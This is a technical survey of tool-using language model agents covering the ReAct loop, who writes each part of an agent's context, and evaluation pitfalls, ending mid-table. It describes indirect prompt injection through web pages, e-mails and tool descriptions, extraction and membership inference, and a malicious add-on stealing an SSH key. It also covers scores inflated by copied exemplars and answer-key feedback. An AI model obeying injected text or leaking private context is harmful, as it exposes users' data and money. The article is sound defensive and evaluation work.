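# Context leakage and prompt injection in tool-using language model agents

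## How a reasoning-and-acting agent works and what its context holds

A language model agent is a program that carries out a task over several steps using a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. At each step, the model writes a command, and ordinary software runs it and returns the result to the model as text. With access to a search engine, a mailbox or a payment account, an agent can look things up, answer email and spend money.

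An agent's context is everything the model receives as input at a given step. Context leakage happens when private material in the context reaches someone who has no right to see it. Prompt injection happens when someone gets their own instructions into the context and the agent follows them. The injection is direct if a user types the instructions, and indirect if the agent reads them in a web page, an e-mail or a tool's reply. Chatbots have both problems too, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives three reasons to treat agents separately: they act with delegated authority, they store memories and partial plans between steps, and they read pages, tickets and documents whose authors may be writing for the agent rather than its user.

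### The loop

In 2022, the usual ways of prompting a model had it either reason in text without being able to check facts, or issue actions without room to reason. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for reasoning and acting, combined the two. It expanded the agent's possible actions from the set A that the environment accepts to include all of language, L. An action from A goes to the environment and returns an observation. An action from L, called a thought, doesn't affect the environment or return an observation, but it joins the context, where later steps can use it. A thought may break a goal into parts, track progress, supply common sense or change the plan after a surprise.

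One of their test beds was ALFWorld, a text game of household chores that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, built on top of a visual simulator. It has six types of task: put an object somewhere, put two of them there, clean, heat or cool an object before putting it away, or examine it under a lamp. The game describes a room in words, accepts short commands and answers from templates. A failed command gets the reply "Nothing happens", with no reason given. Agents train on 3,553 tasks, and the harder of the two test sets has 134 games in rooms they have not seen. A short invented game in the same style, where the task is to put a clean mug on a shelf, might run like this:

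| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need a mug, then the sink, then the shelf. Mugs are often on countertops. | go to countertop 1 | Countertop 1 has a plate 1 and a mug 2 on it. |
| 2 | (none) | take mug 2 | You pick up mug 2. |
| 3 | The mug must be clean first. | clean mug 2 with sink 1 | Nothing happens. |
| 4 | I am still at the countertop. I should go to the sink. | go to sink 1 | Sink 1 has a spoon 1 in it. |
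| 5 | (none) | clean mug 2 with sink 1 | You clean mug 2. |
| 6 | Now the shelf. | go to shelf 1 | Shelf 1 is empty. |
| 7 | (none) | put mug 2 on shelf 1 | You put mug 2 on shelf 1. |

The agent made seven environment queries (actions that each returned an observation), one of which was wasted. It recovered at step 4 because the failed command and its bare reply were still in the context. Agents do not always recover. Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent which always picks its most likely action tends to repeat a failed command, because the reply contains nothing to learn from. Yao and colleagues found that ReAct agents sometimes got stuck repeating earlier thoughts and actions.

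Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, give a compact notation for all this. The fixed part of the context is c = ⟨p, q⟩. Here p is general material, the designer's instructions together with any exemplars (worked examples that show the model how to do a task), and q is the task at hand. The history after t steps is

hₜ = ⟨r₁, a₁, o₁, …, rₜ, aₜ, oₜ⟩,

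with r for thoughts, a for actions and o for observations. The model then produces the next thought and action from both parts:

rₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | c, hₜ).

The environment executes aₜ₊₁ and returns oₜ₊₁, the history grows by three items, and the program calls the model again until the task ends. In the mug game, o₃ is "Nothing happens", and the model conditions on it in every step from the fourth onward. If a third party had planted a sentence in o₃, the model would condition on that sentence in the same steps.

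Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg (2026) point out in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* that each model call is independent of the last, so the context has to carry whatever the agent needs to remember. The surrounding program decides what to include, and even small choices have measurable effects. When the researchers dropped past thoughts from one ReAct agent's history and kept only the tool calls and results, the agent did worse on reasoning tasks and slightly better on coding tasks.

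### From worked examples to trained tool calling

ReAct became well known through its 2022 results. With two exemplars in the prompt, Google's PaLM-540B model completed 71% of the ALFWorld test games. BUTLER, an agent that Shridhar and colleagues had trained on about 100,000 expert demonstrations per task type, completed 37%, hence the often-quoted gain of 34 points. But the 71% came from the best of six prompts. The average over the six was 57% and the worst was 48%, still above the 45% of the best prompt without thoughts. Yao and colleagues also mention a fine-tuned GPT-2 that did much better than BUTLER, but they left it out of the comparison because its training covered all task types at once.

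The other interactive test was WebShop, in which an agent shops on a simulated site. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled it with 1.18 million real products from Amazon and 12,087 written shopping instructions. The agent can search or click, and when it buys something the environment computes a reward:

reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within budget) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1).

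An instruction might be to buy waterproof sneakers with soft soles, in black and blue, for less than 90 dollars. It specifies two attributes (waterproof and soft soles), one option (the color) and a price limit, so sneakers that meet every requirement except the soft soles get a reward of 3/4. Only a reward of 1 counts as success. ReAct with a single example succeeded on 40.0% of 500 test instructions, compared with 29.1% for an agent trained on human demonstrations and 59.6% for expert human shoppers.

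Rozanov and Rei (2024), in *StateAct*, counted between 352 and 591 words on average in a ReAct exemplar for ALFWorld, and each game needed two, both showing the same type of task as the test. These figures and this style of prompt are now out of date, as developers have moved much of that teaching into training. According to *How tool use works*, part of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the company optimised Claude on thousands of successful runs with the exact formats of certain common tools, such as a command shell, a text editor and a browser. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, made this transition within a single training run. They started with exemplars in the prompt and gradually removed them until the model called its tools without any.

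The loop has hardly changed. In Anthropic's version, the application sends the user's message with a list of tools, and the model replies with one or more structured requests to use them. The application, not the model, runs these requests. It then appends the results and sends the whole conversation back, repeating this until the model stops making requests. Peleg Pelc and colleagues found the same pattern in two popular open-source agents, the programming agent OpenCode and the personal assistant OpenClaw, which has access to the user's computer.

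Agents still use exemplars, but a program now looks them up. Gupta and colleagues tested agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday errands across nine simulated apps. Showing the agent the solved task most similar to its current one raised its success rate by 29 points over showing no exemplar, and by 16 points over showing a fixed, hand-written one. The solved tasks came from the benchmark's training set, but Gupta and colleagues note that in practice a designer could take them from an existing system, which would mean using the records of real users.

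### What the context holds and who writes it

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) treats the context as something software assembles at run time from many components. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which one module selects material for the context and another trims it to size before the ReAct loop begins. For security, it is useful to know who wrote each component of the context.

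| Part of the context | Who writes it | What it may contain |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's designer | Rules, role, confidential business logic |
| Exemplars | The designer, or earlier runs of an agent | Solved tasks, sometimes with real people's details |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever supplies the tool | Name, purpose, parameters, advice on use |
| Request | The user | The task |
| Retrieved memory | Earlier sessions, with this user or with others | Preferences, past cases, stored notes |
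| Observations | Anyone who can write to the environment | Web pages, e-mails, files, product listings |
| Feedback | The environment, a test program, a person or another model | An error message, a pass or fail, a hint |
| The agent's own notes | The model | Thoughts, plans, summaries of older steps |

Some of these boundaries are less clear than they look in a table. Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, documentation from 2025, explains that the company's interface builds one system prompt from the tool definitions and the designer's own instructions. This puts a tool supplier's words beside the designer's in the most authoritative part of the context. The same page calls detailed descriptions by far the most important factor in how well tools work. Tool results return to the model in a message with the user's role, inside a block that marks them as results.

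When a history grows too long, both OpenCode and OpenClaw replace the older part with a summary. Peleg Pelc and colleagues found that OpenClaw presents this summary as a message from the user, while OpenCode presents it as a message from the assistant. If the older part included a stranger's web page, anything the summary keeps from that page is now labeled as coming from the user or the model.

Labels matter because the model has few other ways to tell where a piece of text came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the model's input as a single stream of tokens, the word fragments that models process, with tags dividing it into roles such as system, user, assistant and tool. Each role is supposed to carry a degree of authority. The system prompt outranks the user, and the agent should treat tool output as information, not as commands. But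 a tag is also text in the stream, so it works only as far as training has taught the model to respect it. Ye and colleagues found that the style of a passage often influences the model more than its tag does.

Any part of an agent's context can influence any later action, so a line in a product listing can in principle affect a payment. The agent can also reproduce any part of its context in later output, so a customer's address in an exemplar can turn up in a reply or in a web request to someone else's server. Recent security work starts from these risks. *Agentao* (2026), which presents a system for running agents under fixed policies, does not assume that natural-language instructions form a reliable security boundary. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) treats the tools and the surrounding software as trusted and the model as untrusted. This division is possible because the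 application executes each call, so ordinary code can refuse a call that the model requests.

### Two meanings of leakage

Researchers use the word leakage for two different faults, and the same exemplar can be guilty of both.

In the security sense, context leakage means that private context reaches an outsider. An agent can leak it through its answer or the arguments of a tool call, even without an attacker. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to debug a local application and e-mail a report to a teammate. Every step matches the request, but the agent sends sensitive data with the report.

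In the evaluation sense, leakage means that the context gives the agent the answer, so its score overstates its ability. This can happen when an exemplar solves nearly the same problem as the test, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on ALFWorld to this similarity. Feedback can also leak the answer. In MINT, a benchmark whose context Peleg Pelc and colleagues chart, the agent proposes a solution and then learns whether it was right and how many tries remain, which is easier than having to answer once. WebShop would have the same problem if a designer showed the agent its reward and let it shop again, because the reward depends on product attributes that the environment otherwise hides.

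A store of past cases like the one Gupta and colleagues tested can disclose private records, which harms the people in them. It can also inflate the agent's test score, which misleads whoever buys or deploys the agent. Someone has to ask whose cases are in the store and whether the agent will find matches as close in daily use as it did in the test.

### Three attackers

The user is the attacker with the most direct access, able to type into the context, read the replies and try again after each refusal. This allows direct injection, as well as extraction, in which the user gets the agent to reveal private contents of its context. Membership inference is a more indirect technique, in which the user works out from the agent's behaviour whether a particular record is in the context without reading it. These attacks matter far more when the exemplars come from other customers or several people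 share one memory than when the context holds only the user's own material.

A stranger never talks to the agent directly, but can write content that it reads, such as a web page, an e-mail, a support ticket or a product description. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* describes this adversary as one who "controls content, not code". The attacker wants the agent to make a tool call with arguments the attacker has chosen, for instance to change the account for a payout, send a refund to the wrong person or pass on a secret. Strangers usually cannot see the agent's replies, so to steal information they need the agent to send it out. WebShop is harmless in this respect because nothing in it is really for sale, but its observations consist largely of text by Amazon sellers. An agent on a live shopping site reads the same sort of text while having access to a payment card. Yao and colleagues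 recognized the danger in 2022 and limited their ReAct experiments to sites with no private information and no harmful actions.

The supplier of a tool can reach the agent in more ways than a stranger can. The tool's description enters the context before the agent acts, its results enter after every call, and its code may run on the user's machine. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026) lists tool suppliers among the outside parties that an agent's builder should distrust, including those behind MCP servers, which connect agents to tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* describes an image-generation add-on with hidden code that reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other machines, and sends it to a remote server. Even a model that resisted every injected instruction would not prevent this theft,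 because the code does not go through the model.

Studies differ in which of these people they trust, so their assumptions are worth checking before comparing results. *What Guides the Agent?* assumes an honest user, so a defence that does well under its assumptions may do nothing against extraction. *Agentao* allows for hostile input from the user's prompt, from documents and web pages, and from tools and their providers. One person can also fill two of the roles. If an agent saves what one user types and retrieves it for the next, the first user is also a stranger whose text the agent reads.

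## Checking whether examples and feedback give the agent the answer

An agent's score measures how many tasks it completed, regardless of how it completed them. An agent that copies a solved example, or tries options until the feedback marks one correct, can score as well as an agent that works out the answer. The difference shows later, when the agent faces tasks that resemble no example and gets no feedback on its attempts. Testers can detect it earlier by removing the examples and the feedback one at a time and measuring how far the score falls.

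### Swapping the exemplars

The best-known test of this kind was on ReAct, which gives the agent two ALFWorld exemplars of the same task type as the test game. In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) changed only the exemplars. They took one exemplar from another task type in one condition and both in another, so that an agent with something to clean saw two games about cooling. They ran the GPT-3.5 models on all 134 test games but, to limit the cost, ran GPT-4 and Claude Opus on only 60, ten of each type.

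| Model | Games | Both exemplars match | One matches | Neither matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 27.6% | 28.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44.7% (2024 preprint), 50.7% (2025 journal version) | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4, older version | 60 | 23.3% | 16.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4, newer version (journal only) | 60 | 26.7% | 20% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus | 60 | 56.6% | 60% | 6.6% |

With no matching exemplar, every model fell below 7%. With one mismatched exemplar, only GPT-3.5-Instruct dropped sharply among the four models in the 2024 preprint, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*. GPT-4 lost only four games out of 60, and the other two models did slightly better than before. One matching exemplar therefore seems to have been enough for most of these models, although the preprint and the journal version both describe a significant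 drop.

The collapse in the last column might be due to missing commands. The prompt doesn't list the game's commands, so the agent has to learn them from the exemplars, and two games about cooling don't show it the command for cleaning a mug. Two further experiments with GPT-3.5-Instruct make it unlikely that missing commands fully explain the collapse. In the first, Bhambri and colleagues used heating games as exemplars for the simplest task, putting an object somewhere. A heating game includes every step of that task, yet success fell from 18% to zero. In the second, the exemplars put away one object and the task was to put away two. Success fell from 52% to 9%, although this task also needed no new commands.

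When they replaced object names in the exemplars with synonyms, GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6% and the older GPT-4 from 23.3% to 13.3%. We should be cautious about reading these drops as a sign of literal copying, because the replacement also changed letters inside other words. In the printed prompt, "open" has become "oballpointpen" and "potato" has become "saucepanato", so the exemplars demonstrated a command that the game doesn't accept.

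They also tested whether ReAct's thoughts improved performance. When they replaced every thought in the exemplars with advice to take a deep breath and go step by step, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 30%, slightly above its normal result. The newer GPT-4 scored 70% without thoughts, compared with 26.7% with them. But Claude Opus dropped from 56.6% to 30% with the deep-breath version, so the paper's claim that the content of the thoughts hardly matters fits the GPT models better than Claude.

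The journal version adds WebShop, where the researchers varied the thoughts but didn't swap exemplars. No model scored above 9%, compared with the 40% that Yao and colleagues reported. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that their scores were lower because their randomly drawn instructions had less in common with the exemplars. This is doubtful, because Yao and colleagues used a single exemplar for all 500 of their instructions, few of which can have matched it closely.

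Some failures in these experiments came from output format rather than exemplars or reasoning. GPT-4o scored zero in every ALFWorld condition because it added explanations to its commands, which the game could not parse. The Claude models also scored zero until the researchers told them to output only the action. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%. A tester who sees a score of zero should read the transcripts before drawing conclusions about copying.

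### How close a match the agent needs

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are out of date. *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same collapse after the same swap in a robot-control model that looks up recorded demonstrations as it moves. Demonstrations of the wrong task cut the model's success rate from 87.9% to 1.7% on 12 tasks its developers had used to prepare it, and from 26.2% to 0.6% on eight tasks that were new to it.

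Li and colleagues compared ways of choosing five demonstrations of the right task, across 19 tasks. The five that looked most like the current scene gave 55.7% success, about the same as five chosen at random (55.5%). Five that had worked well in earlier trial runs gave 66.4%. When two tasks shared a scene and differed only in the goal, selecting by similarity picked demonstrations of the right task only about half the time.

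Text agents show a milder version of this. In the AppWorld experiments by Gupta and colleagues, showing the agent the most similar solved task raised its success rate by 29 points, while showing it a randomly chosen one raised it by 24. Most of the gain therefore came from seeing any solved task, perhaps because it showed how to call the apps. Similarity mattered more for consistency. The share of tasks that the agent solved in repeated runs rose from 43.5% with a random example to 57.1% with the most similar one. Examples also helped on a harder test set involving apps that none of them used, which copying alone can't easily explain.

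An example that closely matches the question can also do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes reasoning models that treated a similarly worded example as equivalent to the question and copied its steps, and sometimes its conclusion. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) found that correct examples could lower accuracy when their inputs were of a different kind from the question's, particularly for smaller models and harder tasks. Testers can check for copying by writing an example that resembles the task on the surface but has a different solution. If the agent gives the example's answer, it is copying, and this is more direct evidence than a fall in the average score.

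### What each kind of feedback gives away

Feedback can also supply the answer. The table goes from the kind that gives away least to the kind that gives away most.

| Feedback | Example | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain observation | "Shelf 1 is empty" | A fact about the environment |
| Error message | A database reports that a column does not exist | That a step failed, and perhaps why |
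| Pass/fail verdict | A program fails its tests | Whether the attempt worked, by a check that can also run in real use |
| Verdict from the answer key | "Wrong", after comparison with the stored answer | Whether the answer is right, which nobody could tell it in real use |
| Written hint | "You ignored the price limit" | Anything the writer knows, up to the answer itself |

An agent will have observations and error messages in real use, so a score that depends on them is valid. They also reveal less about whether an answer is right than one might expect. In *Closing the Reflection Gap*, Zhu (2026) had models write database queries, look at the results or error messages and then judge whether they had answered the question. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters misjudged 54.3% of the answers it marked as wrong and 25% of those it marked as right. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded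 only correct answers, lowered the first figure only to 44.4%, while adding a reward for correct judgments lowered it to 7.7%.

A verdict tells the agent whether its attempt is correct. Both kinds of verdict in the table give a single yes or no, but only one of them will exist after deployment. A programming agent can still run a project's tests on every attempt, but an agent answering a customer's question has no stored answer to compare with, because if there were one, the customer wouldn't need the agent.

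### Guessing until the verdict changes

Take a question with four options and an agent that knows nothing about the subject. It guesses, hears only "right" or "wrong", never repeats a rejected option and has three tries. Its chance of success is

1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) + (3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 75%.

With a single try, the same agent scores 25%, so the other 50 points come entirely from the verdicts. An agent that forgot which options it had tried and guessed at random on each of the three tries would still score 1 − (3/4)³, or about 58%.

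The same reasoning gives a baseline for agents that do know something. After an agent is told that its answer to a four-option question is wrong, a blind guess among the remaining three options is right a third of the time. An agent that learns anything from the feedback beyond which option to rule out should therefore beat 33.3%. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, ran this test with five models on 709 mathematics questions. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o corrected 33.4%, no better than guessing. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, which is worse than guessing.

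All five models still scored higher with the verdict than when they reconsidered without one, partly because they kept between 97% and 99.9% of their correct answers when told they were right. Reconsidering without a verdict barely changed their accuracy, and Tao and colleagues report the same pattern in newer GPT-5 series models.

### Reflexion and the answer key

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built an agent that retries tasks it has failed. One model, often running as a ReAct agent, tries the task, and an evaluator scores the result. If the attempt failed, a model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the program puts the latest notes, usually no more than three, into the context for the next attempt. The model's weights never change, so everything it learns is in those notes.

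On ALFWorld, Reflexion completed 130 of the 134 games. The game itself signals when a task is complete, so no answer key was involved. A rule ended any attempt that kept repeating an action or went past 30 actions. But the agent had a dozen trials, with the room reset after each failure, so its result should not be compared directly with ReAct's 71%, which came from single attempts. Shinn and colleagues ran a fairer comparison between agents that retried with notes and agents that retried without them. The agents without notes stopped improving after six or seven trials.

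In their test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, a program by contrast compared the agent's answer with the stored one between attempts and told the agent whether they matched. The agent retried only the questions it had got wrong. Shinn and colleagues write that Reflexion corrected mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". The agent never saw the answer, but it learned from the answer key which of its answers to change. Guessing doesn't explain the gain, since plain retries fixed none of the failed questions. Still, a deployed agent would not know which questions to retry.

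Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, measured how much it helps to know when an answer is right. They had models review and revise their answers for up to two rounds. In one condition, revision stopped as soon as an answer matched the answer key. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model | Test | First answer | Revised, with answer key | Revised, without it |
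|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Without the answer key, every gain became a loss. The models couldn't reliably judge their own answers, and when GPT-3.5 changed an answer on the mathematics test, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong one right. When the answer key is used to choose which answers to revise, the model never changes a right answer, so its score can't fall.

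CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so an agent that eliminated each rejected answer and guessed among the rest would correct half its errors in two retries (1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/2). This guessing baseline would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% GPT-3.5 achieved, and GPT-4 from 82% to 91%, more than GPT-4 achieved by reviewing its work.

Papers still report large gains of this sort. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter LLaMA model rose from 20% to 63% on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, when it was told each time that its answer was wrong. A majority vote over ten of its answers, without this feedback, reached 23%. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers and no options to eliminate, the same method raised the model's score from 7% to 12%, while the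 vote reached 28%. Eliminating wrong options would produce this pattern, but it can't be the only factor, because another method in the same comparison used the same feedback and reached only 22% on GPQA.

### When the agent writes its own hints

A hint from a person or model that has seen the answer can contain the answer, and then the score measures little more than the agent's ability to read the hint. Reflexion's notes are less likely to leak the answer because the agent writes them from what it has already seen. But the notes can be wrong, and the agent will read them on its next attempt.

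Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026), in *Honest Lying*, examined logs of Reflexion playing ALFWorld with GPT-3.5-Turbo. From the 50 games in which the agent had needed at least one note, they selected the 16 in which at least half of the later notes nearly repeated earlier ones. None of the 121 notes from those 16 games named the object in the task. In one game, the task was to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 notes were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the game restated the task at every reset. When the researchers reran the 16 games with the memory wiped before each attempt, the agent solved two on the first try. Those two had taken seven and eight attempts with notes.

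The 0 out of 121 figure comes from games chosen because the notes had got stuck, so it is not an error rate for Reflexion as a whole. It also depends on the model. On the same 16 games, GPT-4o-mini named the right object in all 142 of its notes but solved only two games.

Dixit and colleagues attribute stuck notes to pass-or-fail feedback, which leaves the model to invent a reason for the failure. They found stuck notes in 32% of the ALFWorld games that needed any notes, 46% of HotpotQA questions and 82% of the WebShop tasks they counted, but in only 17% of programming problems (4 of 23), where a failed unit test shows exactly which check went wrong. The explanation is plausible, but these figures come from four different benchmarks rather than the same tasks with different feedback, and the HotpotQA figure instead counts questions that the agent never got right.

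They came closer to a direct test by changing the feedback within ALFWorld. A program listed the actions that had received the reply "Nothing happens" and gave the list to the model that wrote the notes. The share of notes naming the right object rose from zero to 86%. However, the new prompt also restated the task, including the object's name, so the list of failures may have contributed little to the improvement. The agent solved 3 of the 16 games, one more than without notes.

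### Running the controls

To test for copying, the tester should first put the list of commands or tool descriptions in the agent's instructions, so that swapping an example removes only a worked solution. The tester can then run the same tasks with no example, a random one, one from another task type, and the one the system would normally choose. Comparing results task by task is better than comparing averages. In Li and colleagues' test on unfamiliar tasks, 41 of 160 paired runs succeeded only with the right demonstrations and none succeeded only with the wrong ones, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Chance could easily explain the four games that GPT-4 lost in the ALFWorld test, though.

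The agent should get only the feedback it will get in real use, and it should decide for itself when to stop. If it will have a test program in real use, it can have that program during evaluation too, as long as the score comes from a separate set of tests that it never sees. The report should give the result of the first attempt alongside the final one.

An agent that retries also needs to be compared with a baseline that gets as many attempts. To test whether written notes help, the baseline should get the same verdicts and the same limit on environment queries, but no notes. A larger query limit can raise the score by itself. If the questions have n options and the agent gets k tries with verdicts, the guessing baseline is k/n. Where there are no verdicts, a majority vote is a simple baseline. Huang and colleagues tested a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 debate each other's answers.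 It scored 83.0% on school mathematics using nine responses per question, while a majority vote over nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

Finally, the test tasks have to be new to the agent's store of exemplars, which means removing near-copies as well as exact duplicates. AppWorld has three variants of each scenario, and a stored solution to one would come close to solving the other two. All variants of a scenario should therefore go either in the store or in the test set. If the system saves its own successes as exemplars, the store will keep growing after launch and may later contain near-copies of test tasks that were new at first.

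## Choosing how many environment queries to allow

An agent allowed 50 environment queries per task usually completes more tasks than the same agent allowed 10, even when it gets no verdicts to exploit. But the gain shrinks as the limit rises, and an agent pursuing a mistaken approach can use all its queries, however many it is allowed, without getting closer to its goal. The developer has to decide at what point further queries are no longer worthwhile.

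The query budget, or cap, is the largest number of queries the agent may make on one task. The agent often makes fewer, because it finishes or gives up first, and fewer still return new information. Suppose a shopping agent with a cap of 15 runs a search, opens a product, goes back to the results, opens the same product again and buys it. It has used five queries, but only three returned new information: the search results, the product page and the order confirmation.

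Papers also differ in what they count. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) caps agents at 100 rounds, but an agent can call several tools in one round, so it can make more than 100 queries.

### How completion rises with the cap

In *MemCo*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the same ALFWorld household games with caps of 10, 30 and 50, using the open model Qwen3-32B. Their baseline agent relies on its prompt and stores no past experience. Their system, MemCo, adds a memory built from other games. Each of four agents keeps detailed notes on the places it has been, and all four share general procedures, such as cleaning an object before putting it away. At every step, a program picks the few notes that fit the agent's current situation.

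| Room layouts | Agent | Cap of 10 | Cap of 30 | Cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Baseline | 36.36% | 79.72% | 92.21% |
| Familiar | MemCo | 65.58% | 96.10% | 96.43% |
| New | Baseline | 28.57% | 79.69% | 95.71% |
| New | MemCo | 51.43% | 97.50% | 100% |

A cap of 10 queries is too low for many of these games. The mug game in the first section took seven queries even though the agent found a mug in the first place it looked. If it had searched two empty countertops first, it would have come close to the limit.

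On familiar layouts, raising the cap from 10 to 30 queries improves the baseline's score by 43.36 points, or 2.17 points per added query. Raising it from 30 to 50 adds 12.49 points, or 0.62 per query. For MemCo, the gain per query falls from 1.53 points to 0.02. Its total gain from 30 to 50 is 0.33 points, or about one game in 300. That is smaller than the standard deviation of MemCo's score on these layouts in the main experiments, which was 1.8 points over three runs, so its score is effectively flat after 30.

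Good memory can replace many queries. With a cap of 30, MemCo completes more games than the baseline with 50, on both sets of layouts. Linear interpolation between the baseline's results at 10 and 30 suggests that it would need a cap of about 23 to match MemCo's result at 10. MemCo's notes already contain information that the baseline has to find by looking around. In the main experiments, MemCo used an average of 9.7 queries per familiar game and the baseline used 16.9. These figures exclude the queries used to build the memory in earlier games, so MemCo saves queries overall only if the agent goes on to play many similar games.

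Dividing the gain by the size of the increase makes a higher cap look more expensive than it is, because a game that is already finished uses none of the extra queries. Take 100 baseline games. When the cap rises from 30 to 50, only the 20.28 unfinished games continue, for at most 20 queries each. That makes at most 406 extra queries for 12.49 more completed games, or about 32 queries per game gained. The same calculation for the other cases gives:

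| Agent (familiar layouts) | Change in cap | Points gained per query added to the cap | Most queries used per extra completed game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 to 30 | 2.17 | 29 |
| Baseline | 30 to 50 | 0.62 | 32 |
| MemCo | 10 to 30 | 1.53 | 23 |
| MemCo | 30 to 50 | 0.02 | about 240 |

For the baseline, each extra completed game takes at most slightly more queries when the limit rises from 30 to 50 than when it rises from 10 to 30. The baseline completed 62% of the games it had failed at 30 queries once it was allowed 50, so most of those games only needed more queries. MemCo uses almost all of its queries after the first 30 on games that it still fails.

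### Acting again or thinking longer

More queries give an agent time to finish a long task and let it explore, go back from a dead end or try again. Developers can instead use the same computing power for longer reasoning before each action. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using Google's Gemma 3 12B model on 62 test tasks from WebArena, which has agents work on working copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map service.

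The researchers capped queries at 30, although most tasks need only about six steps. The baseline agent, which reasons briefly before each action, completed 23.81% of tasks. Raising the cap would probably have helped it little, because it could already end a run whenever it thought it had finished. To make it use more queries, the researchers instead prompted it to reconsider each time it declared the task complete. It could then confirm its answer or continue working.

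This raised success to at least 28%. For a similar amount of computing, success rose by less than three points when the agent was told to think again up to four times before each action, or when three, five or seven candidate actions were sampled and the most common was taken. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time when asked to check a finished task, but only 15% of the time when told to think longer, and then it mostly reordered its subtasks. The paper's explanation is that an action, such as opening the next product page to see the price, can return new information, while more thinking can only rearrange what the agent already has.

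The explanation is convincing, but a gain of about four points on 62 tasks is only two or three tasks. Repeated checking also lowered performance on the map tasks, possibly because the agent replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Across all tasks, performance fell at the largest number of checks. Huang and colleagues saw a similar drop when they asked models to revise answers without an answer key.

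### Agents trained for one budget

The cap also matters during training. Shen and colleagues trained the same model by letting it attempt tasks and learn from its successes. With a cap of 5 steps, it learned fast but then got worse, and it often stopped too early even when allowed many more steps in testing. With a cap of 20, it learned slowly because successful runs included a lot of aimless clicking, which training also rewarded. To address both problems, they raised the cap during training from 10 to 20 to 30.

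| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks, mostly on live sites) | WebArena (all 812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Cap fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Cap fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Cap rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

On WebVoyager, training with a fixed cap of 30 queries left the agent worse than no training at all. The agent trained with a rising cap had the best average score, but it did worse than the agent trained with a fixed cap of 10 on GitHub tasks (45.2% compared with 70.9%) and Amazon tasks (48.3% compared with 74.1%). Shen and colleagues found that the rising-cap agent sometimes searched the web instead of using a site's own filters, and that these extra queries returned distracting material.

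*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a trained agent gets fewer queries than it is used to. It uses Pass@(K, T), the probability that at least one of K independent runs completes a task when each run has at most T queries. Holding K constant and varying T gives Pass@T, a curve of completion against the query cap. The paper sets K to 8, so its scores are much higher than a user who runs the agent once would see. If an agent has a 10% chance of completing a task in one run, it has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs.

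They trained the open model Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, always with the full budget. They also trained another version with their BudgetMix method, which draws each training task's budget at random from ten levels between 10% and 100% of the full amount. A run that exceeds its budget receives no reward. The table gives Pass@T for a programming benchmark and for FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid of ice without falling into a hole.

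| Task | Training | 25% of budget | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
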